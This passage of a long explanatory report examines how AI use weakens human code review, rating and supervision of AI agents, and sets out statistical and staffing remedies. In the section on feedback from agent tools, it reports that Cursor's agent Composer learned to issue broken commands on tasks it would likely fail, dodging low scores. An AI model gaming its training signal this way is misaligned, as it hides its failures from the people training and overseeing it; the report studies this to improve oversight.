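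A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, particularly if an automated reviewer has already listed the problems. The company saw no increase in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes. But that measure is coarse, because developers often fix a defect without reversing the original change, and some defects surface much later. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but leave open whether it declined.

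In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who could compare their reviewing with before AI, 47% said they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted more often, and 19% said this happened less often. More than half found reviewing more mentally draining than before AI. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and the most overloaded may have been either the keenest to answer or too busy to do so.

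People who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers were more likely to turn to it. Yet 78% of respondents thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. Nobody compared these opinions with the errors that reviewers caught, so they can't show that AI had made up for lost attention.

Most reviewers said they now concentrated more on the design and purpose of a change. This may be a good use of their time if AI catches the simpler mistakes. But one developer told Newman and colleagues that he could no longer go easier on coworkers who usually wrote sound code, because he didn't know how much of it they had written themselves. Reviewers also dealt more often with authors who couldn't explain their own changes.

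The loss may be greatest for future reviewers. In the survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. A junior developer whose agent answers every review comment gets the code fixed without learning why it was wrong. A company may not notice this until its senior reviewers leave.

### Warning signs

A manager can track most of these changes from ordinary work records if she follows the same people over time and looks at totals as well as percentages. Each sign in the table has a harmless explanation, so it is a reason to investigate, not to discipline anyone. She can settle many doubtful cases by planting errors.

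| Warning sign | Possible harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few people find most of the serious faults in red-teaming | They have more hours or easier products | Distinct faults per hour, and faults that only one person found |
| Human red-teamers report fewer faults after automated testing begins | The automated tests find the easy faults first | Overlap between the two when both search the same part of the product |
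| Supervisors approve nearly everything | Nearly everything is safe | Refusals of actions that later caused harm |
| Supervisors interrupt an agent less per action | The agent makes fewer errors | Errors in a random sample of actions, and how soon someone stopped them |
| Supervisors refuse fewer bad actions late in a session | Quicker or less careful people have longer sessions | The same person's refusals early and late |
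| People approve more changes without comment | Automated review has already dealt with the problems | Defects that surface months later, per change |
| People check AI work faster than before | They have become better at checking | Whether the checked work is right as often as their own unaided work |
| Unaided performance falls | The cases are harder | The same person's results on cases of similar difficulty |
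| Supervisors can't explain what they approved | The explanation is in the written record | Their answers about a random sample of recent approvals |
| Junior staff receive fewer explanations from reviewers | They make fewer mistakes | Whether they can find errors without AI |

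## Correcting results with weights, bounds and expert samples

An auditor who has found a skew can sometimes correct the results without recruiting anyone. Every correction fills in judgements that nobody gave, so it depends on an assumption about the missing people or cases. She can make some of these assumptions true by planning ahead, but she can only hope the others are true.

### Weighting the people who stayed

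In the pool of 100 raters, 20 of the 50 careful people and 40 of the 50 hurried people stayed, and average care fell from 75% to 70%. Inverse-probability weighting weights each person who stayed by 1 divided by the chance that someone like them would stay. Careful people had a 40% chance, so each counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. Hurried people had an 80% chance, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people. Each group again counts as 50 people, and the weighted average is (50 × 90% + 50 × 60%)/100 = 75%.

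In post-stratification, the auditor instead divides the target population into groups and scales each group in the pool to its known size in that population. Here the weights are the same, 50/20 and 50/40. The methods differ when many traits affect who stays. Some groups would then be empty, so the auditor has to use a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of staying.

Weighting makes the average less precise. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which credits the method to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, measures the loss with the effective sample size:

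**Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)**

For the 60 people who stayed, the effective sample size is 100²/(20 × 2.5² + 40 × 1.25²), or about 53, which is a small loss. If only one careful person had stayed, she would have a weight of 50, the effective sample size would be about four, and the result would depend almost entirely on her. If no careful people had stayed, weighting could not correct for their absence.

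Weighting also fails if nobody recorded the trait that matters. An auditor who knows only the raters' ages can weight by age, but if careful and hurried people are equally common at every age, the average stays at 70%. When the records capture only part of what matters, weighting can correct only part of the error. *Correctness Conditioning* tested how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches answers. The true rate over all questions was 50.7%, but the rate was higher among questions the model had answered correctly. Weighting those questions by the number of steps in each problem lowered the estimate to 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the error.

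Researchers already weight human feedback on AI, mostly by demographic traits. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people on Prolific and weighted the results to match the American and British populations by age, ethnicity and politics. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 within political groups and 1.3 within ethnic groups.

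Those weights are sensible for questions of taste, but they don't correct for how carefully people made their choices. An AI monitor warned people who typed low-effort messages, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. But this check could miss someone who chatted attentively with two models and then chose between them at random.

Correction is harder when people's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated feedback on 10,232 AI answers, of which 62.5% were satisfactory. When response rates varied only by topic, weighting by topic gave almost exactly the right figure. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the raw feedback gave an estimate of 26%, and weighting by topic raised it only to 38%.

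Morandi and Viswanathan's best method added assumptions about how often satisfied users respond and how much more likely dissatisfied users are to respond. It gave 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%. They think operators can get both quantities from their feedback records, but those records don't show how many dissatisfied users kept quiet. The assumed response rate for satisfied users, about 7%, was also the average rate in the simulation, and a real operator's guess may be less accurate.

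In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to learn from people who never press a rating button. Users often copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy a conversational reply, even a good one. The method therefore estimates how likely a user is to have liked an answer without copying it.

The result is unbiased only if those estimates are right, and copying records alone aren't enough to determine them. If users copy an answer 10% of the time, it could be that everyone liked it and one in ten copied it, or that only one in ten liked it and all of them copied it. The tests used simulated copying, so they don't show how well the method would work with real users.

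Weights suit any result that is an average or a share. In the earlier example of a correct answer competing with a flattering one, they would raise the correct answer's share of votes from 56.7% to the original 62.5%. A developer could apply the same weights when training a reward model. Weights don't help a red team, because they can't reveal faults that nobody found.

### Heckman's model, for traits nobody recorded

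If nobody measured care before people left, an auditor can try to infer it from the pattern of departures. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection bias as the result of leaving a variable out of an equation, and applied the idea to women's employment. His model has two equations:

- **Staying:** a person stays if w·γ + u is greater than 0.
- **Judgement:** y = x·β + ε, which the auditor sees only for people who stay.

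Here w and x are recorded traits, γ and β say how much each trait matters, and u and ε stand for everything unrecorded. If the unrecorded traits that make people stay also make them less careful, u and ε have a negative correlation. Among people with the same recorded traits, the average judgement of those who stay is then:

**x·β + ρσλ**

In this formula, ρ is the correlation between u and ε, and σ is the standard deviation of ε. The last term, λ, is the height of the standard normal curve at w·γ divided by the area under the curve to the left of that point. It is near zero for someone almost certain to stay and grows as staying becomes less likely. The auditor estimates everyone's chance of staying, calculates λ, and adds it to the second equation as the missing variable.

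To separate the effect of λ from the effect of the recorded traits, she needs something that affects whether raters stay but not how they judge, such as a bonus for staying, offered to a random half of them. Suppose 80% of the raters offered the bonus stay, and they catch 72.8% of planted errors, while 50% of the others stay, and they catch 70%. λ is 0.35 for the first group and 0.80 for the second, so the catch rate falls by about 6.2 points for each unit of λ. If everyone had stayed, λ would be zero and the catch rate would be 72.8 + 6.2 × 0.35, or about 75%.

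The bonus must not change how raters work. Higher pay per item might make them more careful or make them rush to complete more items, so a single payment for staying is safer.

Without such a variable, λ is only a curved function of traits that may also predict judgement, and the answer depends on the unrecorded traits following a normal distribution exactly. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) pointed out how fragile the results then become. Manski wrote of the normal model in general that it "trades one set of assumptions for another".

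*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) measured the error in simulations where unrecorded factors strongly affected both the outcome and who was in the data. The errors below are for the kinds of case least likely to be included. For scale, the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Correction | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Exact weights based on recorded traits | 0.68 |
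| Heckman's two-step method, with a variable that affects only selection | 0.002 |
| Heckman's two-step method, without one | 0.78 |

Weighting made the results worse because it gave more influence to rare cases that were in the data for unusual, unrecorded reasons. Howe also applied Heckman's model to published AI test results, which lacked a suitable variable for it. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimated correlation between the unrecorded factors was exactly 1 or −1, which an auditor should treat as a sign that the method has failed.

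Howe suggests that the annotator's identity could sometimes serve as the extra variable. It can't here, because annotators differ in how careful they are, which is what the auditor wants to measure.

### Bounds, when the reasons for silence are unknown

Manski's own proposal was to calculate every answer that the missing data allow. If 60 of 100 people respond and 70% of them prefer answer A, 42 people are known to prefer it. The true share is 42% if none of the 40 silent people prefer A and 82% if all of them do. In general:

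**Lowest possible share = response rate × share among those who responded**

**Highest possible share = lowest possible share + proportion who didn't respond**

The gap between the bounds always equals the proportion who didn't respond, however many people the auditor asks.

Manski illustrated this with 106 homeless men whom researchers interviewed in Minneapolis in December 1985. Six months later, the researchers found 64 of the men, and 21 of those had homes. Ignoring the missing men gives a share of 33%, but the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 59%. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that, except in special cases, researchers can replace such a range with a single figure only by adding assumptions they can't test.

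Even mild assumptions can narrow the range a good deal. In the example with answer A:

| Assumption about the 40 silent people | True share preferring A |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| They like A no more than the people who responded | 42% to 70% |
| Their share is within 20 points of the 70% among those who responded | 62% to 78% |
| Both | 62% to 70% |

An auditor can also work backwards from the decision she has to make. A would lose its majority only if fewer than nine of the 40 silent people preferred it. If that seems implausible, she doesn't need the exact share. Otherwise, she can follow up with the silent people. Reaching 20 of them would halve the gap, whatever their reasons for silence.

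Bounds are of little use when hardly anyone responds. At the 0.6% rating rate of Google's internal coding assistant, the lowest and highest possible shares would be 99.4 percentage points apart.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, narrow the range by having an AI read customers' conversations, including those of people who left no rating. Suppose the AI labels as satisfied 80% of the satisfied customers who left ratings and 30% of the dissatisfied ones. If it labels half of the customers who left no rating as satisfied, 40% of that group really are satisfied, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. With five possible ratings and a cruder AI label, the same reasoning usually gives a range rather than a single answer.

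In tests that used real customer-service conversations but partly simulated data, this narrowed the range by about 89%. If 90% of customers gave no rating on a five-star scale, the plain bounds on the average rating would be 3.6 stars apart, and an 89% reduction would leave them about 0.4 stars apart.

The AI can be inaccurate, but it must make the same mistakes about silent customers as about equally satisfied customers who gave ratings. Long conversations could break this rule because they may leave people too tired to rate and also make them sound more annoyed than they are. The auditor could reduce the problem by comparing conversations of similar length.

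### Correcting an AI judge with experts

An AI can judge every answer, while a developer may be able to afford experts for only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, build on an older method from survey sampling. They measure the AI's average error on the experts' sample and subtract it from the AI's result on everything:

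**Corrected share = AI's share on all answers − (AI's share on the sample − experts' share on the sample)**

Suppose an AI judge approves 82% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 400 of them, it approves 81% and experts approve 74%. The AI is seven points too lenient on the sample, so subtracting seven points from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 75% for all 10,000.

The margin of error depends on how often the AI and the experts disagree about the same answer. If they disagree on 13% of the sample, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a margin of 1.96 × √((0.13 − 0.07²)/400 + 0.82 × 0.18/10,000), or about 3.5 points. The experts' verdicts alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, and the developer would need almost 590 expert verdicts to match the combined result.

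A poor AI judge can make the margin wider, which in this example happens once disagreement exceeds about 19%. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the AI's verdicts less weight when they are less useful. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the AI is biased.

Developers may want to reuse one set of expert verdicts for several models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a related correction that stays valid when the new answers differ from those the experts saw, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of answers.

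The assumption can fail badly. An AI judge might accept 90% of right answers from two models, but 40% of the first model's wrong answers and 60% of the second's, which are more persuasive. If the first model is right 70% of the time, the judge approves 75% of its answers. If the second is right 65% of the time, the judge approves 79.5%. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 70% and (79.5 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 79%, so the worse model appears nine points better.

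*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a real test with biology questions. On a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.53 at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model but only 0.18 for the other. Developers therefore need expert verdicts on each model's answers, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates don't vary between models.

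Prediction-powered inference also moves the original problem to the experts, because its estimate depends on which experts remain. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are acceptable and the experts approve all of those. Experts who catch 90% of the faulty answers approve 73% of the sample, and the corrected estimate is 74%. If careful experts leave and their replacements catch only 60%, the approval rate rises to 82% and the corrected estimate to 83%, although the answers are no better.

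Hidden delegation by the experts is even harder to notice. If they copy the AI judge, their answers no longer disagree with it, so the estimate returns to the AI's uncorrected 82%, with a margin of error of less than one point. The developer should therefore plant errors among the 400 answers to measure how carefully the experts check them.

The sample should also be random, which it won't be if the experts pick the answers they find interesting. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), methods for non-random samples require every kind of answer to have some chance of reaching an expert. If that condition is met, the developer can weight the answers the experts reviewed to resemble the rest, as *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) does.

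### Selective labels: the cases nobody checked

Supervisors of AI agents usually check whatever seems suspicious rather than a random sample. This creates the selective labels problem, in which someone's decision determines which outcomes become known. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives the standard example, bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

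Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and its supervisors check 200 and find 40 errors. If they catch every error in the actions they check, the true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%, because anywhere from none to all of the 800 unchecked actions could be errors. If careful supervisors then leave and the rest check 100 actions and find 15 errors, the company's records will show fewer errors even if the agent makes as many as before.

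*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference isn't designed for outcomes that past decisions have hidden. Weighting may not help either. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. One possible reason is that supervisors never check certain kinds of action, so there are no checked examples of those actions to weight.

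De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with cases where experts consistently make the same decision. That would preserve any mistake the experts share, like the one all 12 teachers accepted in the video on cell division.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that differences between supervisors can also provide information. If a company assigns actions to two supervisors at random, their workloads should contain similar numbers of errors. Say one checks 10% of her actions and finds errors in 3% of her whole workload, while the other checks 40% and finds errors in 6%. If the second supervisor checks everything the first would have checked, about one in ten of the extra actions she checks contains an error.

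This works only if both are equally good at spotting errors. A court will notice that a defendant hasn't come back, but a careless supervisor can check a faulty action and record it as correct.

The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of the remaining actions. If careful reviewers examine 100 of the 800 and find two errors, the best estimate is 16 errors among the 800 and 56 in total. The 95% range for the total is roughly 42 to 96. Before the check, the possible range was 40 to 840.

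### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the auditor recorded before people left and what she can still randomise. Whichever she uses, she should report the bounds beside the corrected figure so that readers can see how much the correction relies on assumptions.

| Situation | Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor recorded care, or whatever else matters, and some people from every group stayed | Weighting | Within each group, those who stayed judge like those who left |
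| She didn't record it, but something random affected who stayed | Heckman's model | The random factor doesn't change judgement, and the unrecorded traits roughly follow a normal distribution |
| She doesn't know why people are missing, but most responded | Bounds | Nothing about the missing people, although mild assumptions narrow the range |
| An AI can judge everything and experts can judge a random sample | Prediction-powered inference | The experts are careful and do the work themselves |
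| Supervisors chose which cases to check | Random checks of the remaining cases | The reviewers recognise errors when they see them |
| The aim is to find faults, not to estimate a rate | None of these | Someone has to do the missing checks |

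## Changing recruitment, pay and task assignment

Statistical corrections estimate what missing people would have contributed. A manager can also try to keep those people, replace them, or give them different work. The right remedy depends on how the pool is losing their judgement, and a remedy for one kind of loss can make another worse.

### Higher pay for unaided work

Higher pay can win back people who left, or who withhold hard tasks, because AI has made their time more valuable elsewhere. It may be worth the cost. For example, one careful rater at $150 an hour who catches 90% of errors does better than three hurried raters at $50 an hour each. If the hurried raters each catch 60% of errors independently, their majority vote catches about 65%.

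That comparison assumes that careful people accept the offer. A manager can check this by testing two fees on randomly chosen raters whose carefulness she has already measured.

More developers declined to take part in METR's research when its pay had fallen and their hopes for AI had risen. Because both had changed, the refusals are weak evidence of how much pay matters. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who feel that way may refuse even a generous fee, or accept it and use AI in secret.

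### Pay for planted errors caught

A bonus for catching planted errors gives hurried raters a reason to slow down and careful raters a reason to stay. Suppose each rater sees 20 planted errors a month and earns $5 for each one she catches. A careful rater earns $90 on average and a hurried one $60. A given hurried rater would match or beat a given careful one by luck in only about 2% of months.

The manager should also deduct $5 for each of 20 correct items that a rater rejects. Otherwise, a rater who rejects everything would earn the full $100. Besides the bonuses, the company pays for the time raters spend on items whose answers it already knows.

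Paying for accuracy doesn't guarantee steady effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid people 35 cents for each statement they correctly judged true or false, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with accuracy. Participants still spent less time on a statement when an AI gave an answer with high confidence. Everyone had the same incentives, so the experiment doesn't show how much the money helped.

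The bonus also rewards hidden delegation. If a hurried rater copies the answers of a model that catches 85% of planted errors, her bonus rises from $60 to $85, so the manager still needs to check for copying.

### Randomly drawn panels

A company can pick users at random from its account records and pay them to judge some answers. Such a panel helps when users have moved to tools that don't ask for feedback, or when only annoyed users press the feedback buttons. If the company invites 500 people at $20 each and 300 accept, the panel costs $6,000 and 40% of the judgements are missing, compared with more than 99% at Google's internal coding assistant.

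A company that needs professionals could draw names from a professional register instead of advertising to job seekers. Either kind of panel fails if the busiest people decline. It also becomes less representative if the same members stay for years, so the company should draw new members regularly.

A sample matched to the population on a few traits can still differ from a random sample. Agarwal and colleagues recruited people who resembled American adults in age, sex and ethnicity, but all of them had already joined Prolific. Some groups, particularly older adults, were scarce there, so the researchers filled the last 5% of places without matching. More than 95% of those who started each stage finished it, which limits bias from dropouts but not bias from who joins Prolific.

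### METR's options for redesigning its study

METR is considering several ways to reduce the number of missing developers and tasks. Shorter, more intensive studies, possibly with higher pay, would require developers to give up AI for less time. A rating company could book people for one well-paid day instead of expecting them to work unaided all year, but it couldn't tell from a single day whether their care declines over months.

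Researchers can prevent withholding by choosing the tasks themselves, and managers can do the same by assigning items instead of letting raters pick them. However, assigned tasks may not resemble real work, especially for programmers who know their own projects well. People can still refuse to take part.

METR could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. Those with AI would then have no reason to withhold the tasks they most want to use it for from the study. But anyone who signs up would risk losing AI for every task instead of about half of them, so more developers who are enthusiastic about AI would decline to take part.

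Suppose METR invites 100 AI enthusiasts and 100 developers who don't mind working without AI. If METR randomises whether AI is allowed on each task, 60 enthusiasts and 90 others accept, so enthusiasts make up 40% of the participants. If it instead randomises whether each developer can use AI for the whole study, only 30 enthusiasts and 90 others accept, and the enthusiasts' share falls to 25%. METR then assigns 15 enthusiasts and 45 others to work with AI, and the same numbers to work without it. If ten of the enthusiasts working without AI quit, enthusiasts make up 10% of that group and 25% of the other, so the comparison is no longer fair.

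METR also warns that this design makes effects harder to detect. Data on 800 tasks from 57 developers would contain about as much information as data on 160 independent tasks if the times for one developer's tasks had a correlation of 0.3.

METR may also use questionnaires and records of ordinary work. These don't require anyone to give up AI, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused.

### Feedback from agent tools

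Careful users who have stopped rating chats may still correct an agent many times a day. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of their turns. The researchers call the most common type of user an expert nitpicker, someone who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent meticulously.

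Giving this feedback takes users no extra time, and some companies already train on it. Cursor's autocompletion model handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe training it on which suggestions users accept. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply a similar method to Cursor's agent and can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

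Feedback signals are easy to misread. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that records a rejection if the user hasn't accepted a suggestion within ten seconds. If someone reads a suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it, the system still records a rejection, so it is most likely to misrecord the responses of careful readers.

Code that users accept isn't necessarily good. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they shared the writing. Yet an automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line when the agent wrote nearly everything. Those users may have checked the code less, or the projects may have differed.

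Models can also learn to exploit gaps in the training signal. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the agent Composer issued a broken command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a low score. It later learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The team fixed both problems, but expects feedback to become rarer as agents work for hours without the user.

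*Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype agent that decides how often to ask people for help based on their edits, the commands they reject and the plans they correct. Its developers have not yet tested it in a user study. Such an agent might ask for help less often from people who approve everything, although these may be the people whose attention most needs checking.

Consent rules also affect whose feedback a company collects. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual Copilot plans, including accepted and edited suggestions, unless users opted out. It does not train on data from business plans, so developers who use Copilot only at work are mostly missing. GitHub partly fills this gap with data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars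 Washington State University staff from using individual plans on the university's code unless they turn training off and get written approval.

Baumann and colleagues relied on developers who had chosen to share their logs and were probably early adopters. The researchers used software to remove names, email addresses and passwords before releasing the logs. An auditor who wants to follow the same people over time needs a stable code for each user, which makes the data harder to anonymise.

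### Giving people only the uncertain cases

When careful people are scarce, a company can save their time for the cases where they help most. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with statements based on Wikipedia. In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate, made without web access, of the chance that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that about 80% of statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

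People took about 40% less time when the AI was certain than when it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true. Their mistakes came mainly from trusting their own information too much, rather than from putting in less effort. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

The researchers then compared how often people and the AI would be right at each level of confidence. At an estimate of 50%, following the AI would be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. At an estimate of 81%, following the AI would be right 81% of the time, but people were right about 78% of the time because they sometimes overruled it when it was right. The best policy was to let the AI decide unless its estimate was between 33% and 69%.

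In September 2024, the researchers tested this policy and several alternatives on a new group of 2,000 people.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, with its estimate | 74.9% |

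Dividing the work mattered more than showing people the AI's estimate. A manager could hide the estimate on uncertain cases with almost no loss of accuracy. This would keep people's judgements independent and let them practise without help.

A better AI leaves people with less to do. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Under that policy, people would receive only 13.9% of statements, and their help would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

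### Confident errors and practice

This policy maximises the number of correct answers, so it treats a wrong date and a wrong drug dose as equally serious. It also leaves nobody to catch the AI's confident errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, about 13 statements in 100 would still be wrong according to the database. If people got 65% of the uncertain statements right, roughly eight of those 13 errors would be in statements that only the AI had judged.

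A manager can weigh the cost of mistakes when deciding whether a person should check the AI's work. Suppose the AI is 98% sure, a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, a missed error costs $2,000 and a check costs $10. The check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $28 on average, so it is worthwhile if false alarms cost less than $18 per check on average. People often wrongly overrule a confident AI, so a reviewer's objection should lead to a second opinion instead of automatically reversing the decision.

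Sending people only uncertain cases also changes what they practice on. The remaining reviewers may be as busy as before, but they never see the ordinary cases where the AI makes confident errors. A company that also cuts its staff to match the workload will have enough people for only about 14% of the cases if the AI fails.

Practice should therefore include ordinary cases without AI, some with planted errors, and feedback on what people missed. Nobody has established how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors whose unaided detection rate fell still did some examinations without AI, so AI-free days may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues told participants the right answer after every statement, but this feedback barely improved accuracy within a session that typically lasted 44 minutes.

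A manager could start by reserving 5% of each person's hours for practice (one day in a 160-hour month), then increase this if people start catching a smaller share of errors without AI help. Supervisors who must take over from an AI also need to rehearse the whole takeover, because judging finished answers doesn't teach them how to stop a process halfway through.

### AI judges and the people who set their standard

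AI can replace scarce raters or help them work faster. Either would make up for having fewer raters, but may not preserve the missing raters' judgement. AI suggestions can shift human labels towards the AI's own, as happened in the experiment with 410 annotators.

GPT-5.6 Sol with web access matched the database's answers about 86% of the time, while people who saw GPT-4o's estimates matched them about 73% of the time. But Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's supposed errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. Annotators had supplied those answers, and three economists then decided where they were mistaken.

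Baumann and colleagues used AI to rate how well each coding session had gone, and it gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100. Two people also rated 100 sessions, and their average score was at least 50 for 88 of them. The similar totals are reassuring, but they don't show that the AI and the people agreed about individual sessions. The researchers also chose models and instructions by comparing the AI's labels with experts' labels, so the experts' judgement shaped the ratings of thousands of sessions they never read.

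If a company replaces 1,000 raters with an AI judge and has two experts write the judge's principles and check its results, the care those two experts take becomes far more important. The company can afford to pay them well. If each spends half an hour on each of 100 test cases at $150 an hour, the total is $15,000. The company should also plant errors among those cases to see whether the experts catch them.

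### What European law requires of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the people who oversee high-risk AI, such as systems that rank job applicants, but has no similar rules for people who rate chatbot answers for training.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the design of these systems. Providers must enable supervisors to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this confirmation rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

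The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but that minimum may be too short for an auditor who wants to follow supervisors for a year.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of both articles unchanged but set these dates:

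- **2 December 2027:** systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028:** high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.
- **2 August 2030:** older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Other systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The same regulation weakened a broader duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now support their staff's learning but needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

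The law doesn't specify how many errors a competent supervisor should catch. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often present an organisational chart as proof that they have properly assigned oversight. Records of how many planted errors supervisors caught would be better evidence of competence, and records of when they stopped the system would help show that they had authority. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. For example, a supervisor who understands automation bias may still approve every case if they have only ten seconds for each.

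### A staffing plan for 10,000 items a month

Suppose a company has the 60 raters who remained in the earlier example, 20 careful and 40 hurried. They check 10,000 AI-written answers a month, at five minutes each. Checking every answer once would take 833 hours and cost about $33,300 at $40 an hour.

An AI judge is confident about 8,600 answers and uncertain about 1,400. The company could divide the work like this:

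| Work | Judgements a month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain answers, with three raters each and the AI's verdict hidden | 4,200 | Better decisions and unaided practice |
| Confident answers where a mistake would be costly | 600 | Catching serious confident errors |
| A random sample of the other 8,000 confident answers | 400 | Estimating how many errors get through |
| Seven planted errors and seven known correct answers per rater | 840 | Measuring care and setting bonuses |

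These 6,040 judgements take about 503 hours, or eight to nine hours per rater. The company can therefore pay $50 an hour plus bonuses averaging $10 an hour, about $30,200 in total. It assigns the items, so raters can't withhold the hard ones. Of the remaining $3,100, the company spends $1,200 on a panel of 60 randomly chosen users, at $20 each, and keeps $1,900 for second opinions. The panel judges tone and usefulness, because the raters' views on these may not represent those of users.

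The planted errors give about 1,260 tests per quarter of how careful raters are, roughly enough to detect a five-point change. They also help estimate how many errors get through. Suppose raters find eight errors in the random sample of 400, and second opinions confirm them all. If raters catch 70% of planted errors, the sample probably contained about 11 errors. At that rate, the 7,600 confident answers that nobody read contain about 217 errors. If that is too many, the company should send more of these answers to people.

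The manager can also use the quarterly results to decide what to change. If the same people start catching fewer planted errors, she should look at session length, deadlines and signs of copying. If each person's results are steady but the average falls, careful people are probably leaving or newcomers are less careful. She should then ask those who left why, test a higher fee, and recruit from a professional register.

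The plan depends on the AI judge's confidence reliably predicting its accuracy. Whenever the company changes the judge or the model that writes the answers, it should check a larger random sample of answers before skipping most of the ones the judge is confident about.
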